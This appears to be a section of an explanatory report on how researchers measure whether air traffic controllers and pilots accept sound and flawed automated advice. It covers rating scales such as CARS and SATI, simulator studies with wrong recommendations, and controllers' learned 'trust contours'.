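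Testing only a small number of flawed advisories also gives an imprecise estimate of how often controllers accept them. If controllers accept 16 out of 20, the true rate is probably between 58 and 92 per cent.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls accepting incorrect advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Other researchers call the first error "automation bias" and the second "algorithm aversion".

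### What controllers' ratings measure

Aviation researchers often measure acceptance with a questionnaire. NASA developed one, the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS), while testing software for Dallas/Fort Worth airport that suggested a runway and a landing order for arriving aircraft. Lee and Davis (1995) describe in *The Development of the Final Approach Spacing Tool (FAST)* how they adapted CARS from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. George Cooper developed that older scale so that engineers could use pilots' judgements in designing an aircraft's stability and controls, according to the reference page *Cooper Harper*.

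A controller using the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS) first decides whether the system is controllable, then whether its faults are tolerable, and finally whether it is satisfactory without improvement. The answers lead to a rating from 1 to 10, where 10 is best, unlike the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best.

| CARS rating | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| 1 | Controllers could not keep the traffic safe |
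| 2 | The system is barely controllable, and controllers must ignore its advisories |
| 5 | Controllers must compensate extensively to achieve adequate performance |
| 8 | There are mildly unpleasant faults, and controllers generally agree with the advisories |
| 10 | Faults are rare, with "nearly 100% agreement with advisories" |

In 1996, controllers at Dallas/Fort Worth used the pFAST software with live traffic during 25 busy arrival periods. *The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment* (Lee and Sanford, 1998) reports an average rating of 7.82. The ratings seem to have reflected the controllers' opinion of the advice, since ratings were higher when controllers agreed more with the runway advisories and lower when controllers thought more of the sequence numbers were wrong.

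In *Development and Validation of the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS)*, Lee, Kerns and Bone (2001) also tested whether controllers gave similar ratings under similar conditions. Twelve controllers worked simulated traffic with and without a tool that predicts conflicts. Agreement between their ratings was 0.78 for one of the two jobs in each team and 0.81 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

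These figures describe the reliability of a group's average, which is higher than that of one person's rating. The reliability of a single rating is

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

where R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of raters. With six controllers in each job, the single-rater figures are about 0.37 and 0.42. CARS may therefore be useful for comparing versions of a tool across a group of controllers, but one controller's 8 means little.

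Controllers' workload explained 36 per cent of the variation in ratings at Dallas and 20 per cent in the other study. The rest could reflect the quality of the advice, job satisfaction or anything else that affects controllers' opinions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective standard of acceptability to check the ratings against, and they left the effect of unreliable tools on CARS for later research. The second gap is the most important, because an acceptance scale is a poor guide to quality if ratings stay high when the advice gets worse.

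With this wording, a system also scores higher when controllers agree with it, whether or not its advice is sound. X's controllers agreed with 92 of 100 advisories, so they could truthfully rate it 9 or 10. Y's controllers rejected 28, so they would probably rate Y lower even though they responded better to its advice.

EUROCONTROL's SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI) is a questionnaire for use in simulations. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) defines trust as willingness to act on what a tool provides, which is closer to acceptance than to a belief that the tool is safe. Controllers rated their overall trust from 0 to 100 per cent before and after a day's exercises, and rated each tool's reliability, accuracy and other qualities from −5 to +5.

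Two groups, of four and 20 controllers, tried early versions in late 2000. Many objected to the percentages. In the larger group, 78 per cent agreed that they either trusted automation or didn't, and the same share agreed that they had varying degrees of confidence in it. The researchers therefore proposed a revision with a yes-or-no question about trust and a percentage scale for confidence. It also includes a question that controllers had suggested: "Would you work live traffic with the tools?"

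Trust scores were low in the larger group's simulation, which had technical problems, so SATI seems to respond to unreliability. Two former controllers reviewed the questions and thought they were broadly reasonable but too complicated. However, the researchers had not yet compared scores with controllers' performance or their use of the tools. Neville Moray, a psychologist who advised them, pointed out that a low score might mean that the system needs changing or that the controllers need more training.

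Controllers' answers about acceptable failure rates show how hard such questions are to answer. Of the larger group, 56 per cent said they needed a minimum level of trust and put it at 99.95 to 100 per cent reliability. When asked how often a tool could acceptably fail, the group answered never, or once in 100,000 interactions. But 99.95 per cent reliability would allow 50 failures in 100,000 interactions. Moray suggested also asking how many failures controllers had experienced in the past month.

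High trust can be a warning sign. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct the system's mistakes. Labelling data is very different from controlling air traffic, but the result is a good reason to observe how people respond to bad advice rather than rely on a trust score.

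### Experiments with wrong advice

The same analysis as for X and Y applies to Zhang and colleagues' diversion study. Eight of its pilots received recommendations without the continuous hints. If Paris and Casablanca were sound recommendations and Hanover was a flawed one, these pilots accepted all 16 sound recommendations and six of the eight flawed ones. Overall, they accepted 22 out of 24, or 92 per cent, the same rate as X.

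The eight pilots who had no AI chose the airport the software would have recommended in 14 of the 16 cases where its recommendation was sound, but in only one of the eight where it was flawed. By comparison, the pilots who received the recommendations made two more good choices and five more bad ones.

The study included only one flawed recommendation, and it always came last. The researchers began with a good one so that pilots would start out trusting the software, as they might with a real system that usually worked. Because the study had so few pilots, its results are compatible with recommendations multiplying the risk of this mistake by anything from 0.92 to 39.

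Wrong advice from a language model had worse consequences in a 2025 simulator study. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues asked 23 pilots to fly a heavily loaded light aircraft out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in extreme heat. The two tests were based on real accidents. In the first, the engine was losing power and the pilot had to abandon the take-off. In the second, the engine worked, but the pilot had to choose a runway, set the aircraft up correctly and climb over the mountains.

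The researchers randomly assigned each pilot one of two assistants. One was a chatbot, based on the general language model Claude 3 Opus, that could search aircraft manuals and other aviation material. The other, LISA, compared the state of the aircraft with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

| Test | Passed with the chatbot | Passed with LISA |
|---|---|---|
| Engine losing power | 0% | 80% |
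| Take-off and climb over mountains | 36% | 100% |

Arnold and colleagues attribute two of the crashes directly to the chatbot, which is strong evidence that pilots may act on false information from a fluent assistant. It doesn't show that the chatbot raised the overall crash rate, because nobody flew the tests without an assistant, and pilots could ignore the one they had. The chatbot, Claude 3 Opus, is also far behind current models.

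LISA's designers built it to recognise the conditions of past accidents, and the tests recreated such conditions. Its success shows that timely warnings are valuable, but the pass rates don't measure whether pilots would reject a wrong warning.

Evidence on conflict detection comes from simpler decisions, and many more of them. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 participants each judged 2,400 times whether two aircraft would come too close, sometimes without help and sometimes with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. The researchers concluded that the advice made participants more accurate, and that inhibitory control, a form of mental restraint, limited how often they followed wrong advice.

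An aid that is wrong 10% of the time gives about 100 pieces of wrong advice in every 1,000 decisions, which is enough to estimate a false-acceptance rate well. But participants who see an error in every ten decisions are constantly reminded to check, unlike a controller who sees one a year. The controllers in MUFASA had even less reason to look for errors, because the researchers had told them that every advisory would solve the conflict.

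Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice can show whether the advice changed their minds. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this design in an identification task to compare members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 9.0 per cent of cases, and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often made the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

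The percentages appear to cover all cases, including those where the advice was right, so they are not false-acceptance rates, which could be much higher. The design also misses errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the system hasn't flagged it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that earlier research found both kinds of error in aviation with non-AI automation.

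Over-reliance may be less common among professionals than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the others used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and often had no knowledge of the subject, so results from the public may not apply to controllers. But Zhang and colleagues' participants were airline pilots doing a familiar task, and they still followed poor advice.

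A display that users ask for doesn't necessarily help them. One controller who tried SATI said it would be very useful for a system to show how confident it was. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested confidence displays with people managing uncrewed vehicles. Showing the aid's confidence didn't improve the accuracy with which they used its advice or raise their trust ratings, but more transparency about the advice did improve accuracy. The researchers suggest that confidence information might be more useful to someone with other work to do at the same time, as a controller would have.

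### Knowing where a tool fails

UK controllers already work with imperfect tools. In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions averaging an hour with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, which also developed Machine Basic Training.

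One controller described a tool that warned of possible conflicts when an aircraft was about to climb. At least half of the conflicts it flagged "were never conflicts", so controllers had to learn which warnings to dismiss. Another said that 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on", but that they had been caught out in certain situations, where they now watched it more carefully.

Procter and Rouncefield call these patterns trust contours. For example, a controller may trust a tool when aircraft are level but check it whenever one is climbing. Controllers learn the contours from experience and by exchanging tips with colleagues on the same shift about what a tool is good for. The researchers conclude that an imperfect AI tool can still be useful if controllers can recognise when it is unreliable.

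This helps explain why controllers can say on a questionnaire that a tool should never fail and then work with one that raises false alarms every day. They can plan around a familiar weakness. The former controllers who reviewed SATI similarly said that equipment is far more dangerous when it fails without anyone noticing. A low acceptance rate can also be a good sign. If half of a tool's warnings are false, someone who used it perfectly would dismiss that half.

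The interviews are better evidence of how controllers learn than of how often they are right. Controllers can recognize a false alarm when the two aircraft pass well apart, and they can learn from it. But a missed conflict may also turn out harmless, and then nobody learns that the tool missed it. Controllers can describe only the weaknesses they have noticed, and the researchers didn't compare their descriptions with a record of the tool's errors.

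Software updates could also make this knowledge outdated. If engineers retrain an AI tool so that it handles climbing aircraft better but crossing traffic slightly worse, an experienced controller will check the wrong cases until they learn the new pattern. Pilots seem to want this kind of knowledge too. In Zhang and colleagues' interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the software took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three wondered why it had given a certain recommendation.

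### What each method leaves out

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Survey or rating scale | What people object to, and whether they want to use a system | Whether they would reject its bad decisions |
| Choices in a simulator | How often people accept sound and flawed advice | What they would do when flaws are rare and lives are at risk |
| Expert examination | Whether the system's decisions follow safe practice | Whether the people using it would notice the unsafe ones |
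| Operational record | What people do at work over months or years | Which of the decisions they accepted were flawed |

EASA's survey could show that professionals wanted to be able to override a machine, but not whether they would do so at the right time. Simulators can test that, although it is unclear how closely people's behaviour in a simulator matches their behaviour at work. One controller told Goillau and colleagues that trust would probably be different in a simulator, where no real aircraft could collide. But Moray had found no difference between how UK military controllers worked in a simulator and how they worked with real aircraft.

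Operational data from real traffic isn't enough to show that acceptance is warranted either. Davis (1997) reports that controllers at Dallas were free to reject the runway advisories but followed them closely, and that the airport's capacity increased. This is good evidence that the advice was useful overall. But if controllers followed a few bad advisories as readily as the good ones, the record would show only closer adherence.

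A combined test could begin in a simulator, with controllers receiving a mix of sound and flawed advisories. The flawed ones should reproduce errors the system really makes, because invented errors may be easier to spot. Other controllers would handle the same traffic without advice, to show what the system adds. All of them would also fill in CARS or SATI, so that researchers could finally check whether high ratings go with a high d′.

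Estimating a false-acceptance rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 responses to flawed advisories. Collecting them requires 500 advisories if one in five is flawed, and 100,000 if one in 1,000 is. Researchers therefore have to make flaws more common than they would be in service, which probably makes people more alert. They could partly correct for this by running some sessions with a single flaw after hours of good advice.

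An autonomous system acts without waiting for anyone to accept its decisions, so the test would have to record interventions instead. Letting a sound decision proceed would count as a hit, and letting a flawed one proceed would count as a false acceptance. The researchers would also need to separate the flaws people missed from those they noticed too late to correct, because better training might help only with the missed ones.

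The next stage could test the system on live traffic without letting it affect the aircraft. Dallas controllers did this with an early version of their software, watching its advice on a separate screen while colleagues handled the traffic. Once a system is in service, experts could review a random sample of the decisions people accepted, as well as those they rejected. If five of 500 accepted decisions were flawed, that would suggest an error rate of about 1 per cent among accepted decisions, which could not be calculated from acceptance logs alone.

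### Who decides which advice was sound

All these calculations require someone to judge which advisories were sound. In Zhang and colleagues' study, four airline pilots discussed the emergencies beforehand. For the heart attack over the Atlantic, they said they would fly to Faro or return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected pilots to dislike the recommendation to fly to Casablanca. But nearly all the pilots in the main study chose Casablanca, with or without AI.

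If the researchers had treated the first group's opinion as the correct answer, the false-acceptance rate for the eight pilots with recommendations would have been 14 out of 16, or 88 per cent, instead of 75 per cent, with no change in the pilots' behaviour. The larger group had a good reason for its choice, since Casablanca was closer, but a majority of the people being tested shouldn't normally set the standard, because any bad habit most of them shared would then count as sound.

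Developers shouldn't set the standard for acceptance alone either. At Dallas, the engineers measured success by how little delay there was, while controllers judged each advisory by the traffic they could see. The software had data on aircraft beyond a controller's view, so some of the advisories that controllers disliked may have been right. But a sequence that reduces delay can still be hard for a controller to manage safely.

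It would be better to have a panel of experienced controllers, from outside the company and the group being tested, judge each advisory before anyone used it. They would rely on the information available at the time, without knowing whether a person or a machine had proposed the advisory. Simulations with different winds and climb rates would help them identify advice that usually works but leaves no margin. The instructors who scored runs for Project Bluebird agreed only moderately, so the panel would need a category for disputed advisories as well as for sound and flawed ones. Researchers could leave the disputed advisories out of the main calculation, then repeat it counting them first as sound and then as flawed to see how much the result changed.

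Controllers are the right experts to judge whether a turn leaves enough room, but they have no special authority to decide whether shorter journeys justify 300 flights a day over one housing estate. The panel for such a route would need to include residents and passengers, and its members might still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If they did, the route would belong in the disputed category, however often controllers accepted it.
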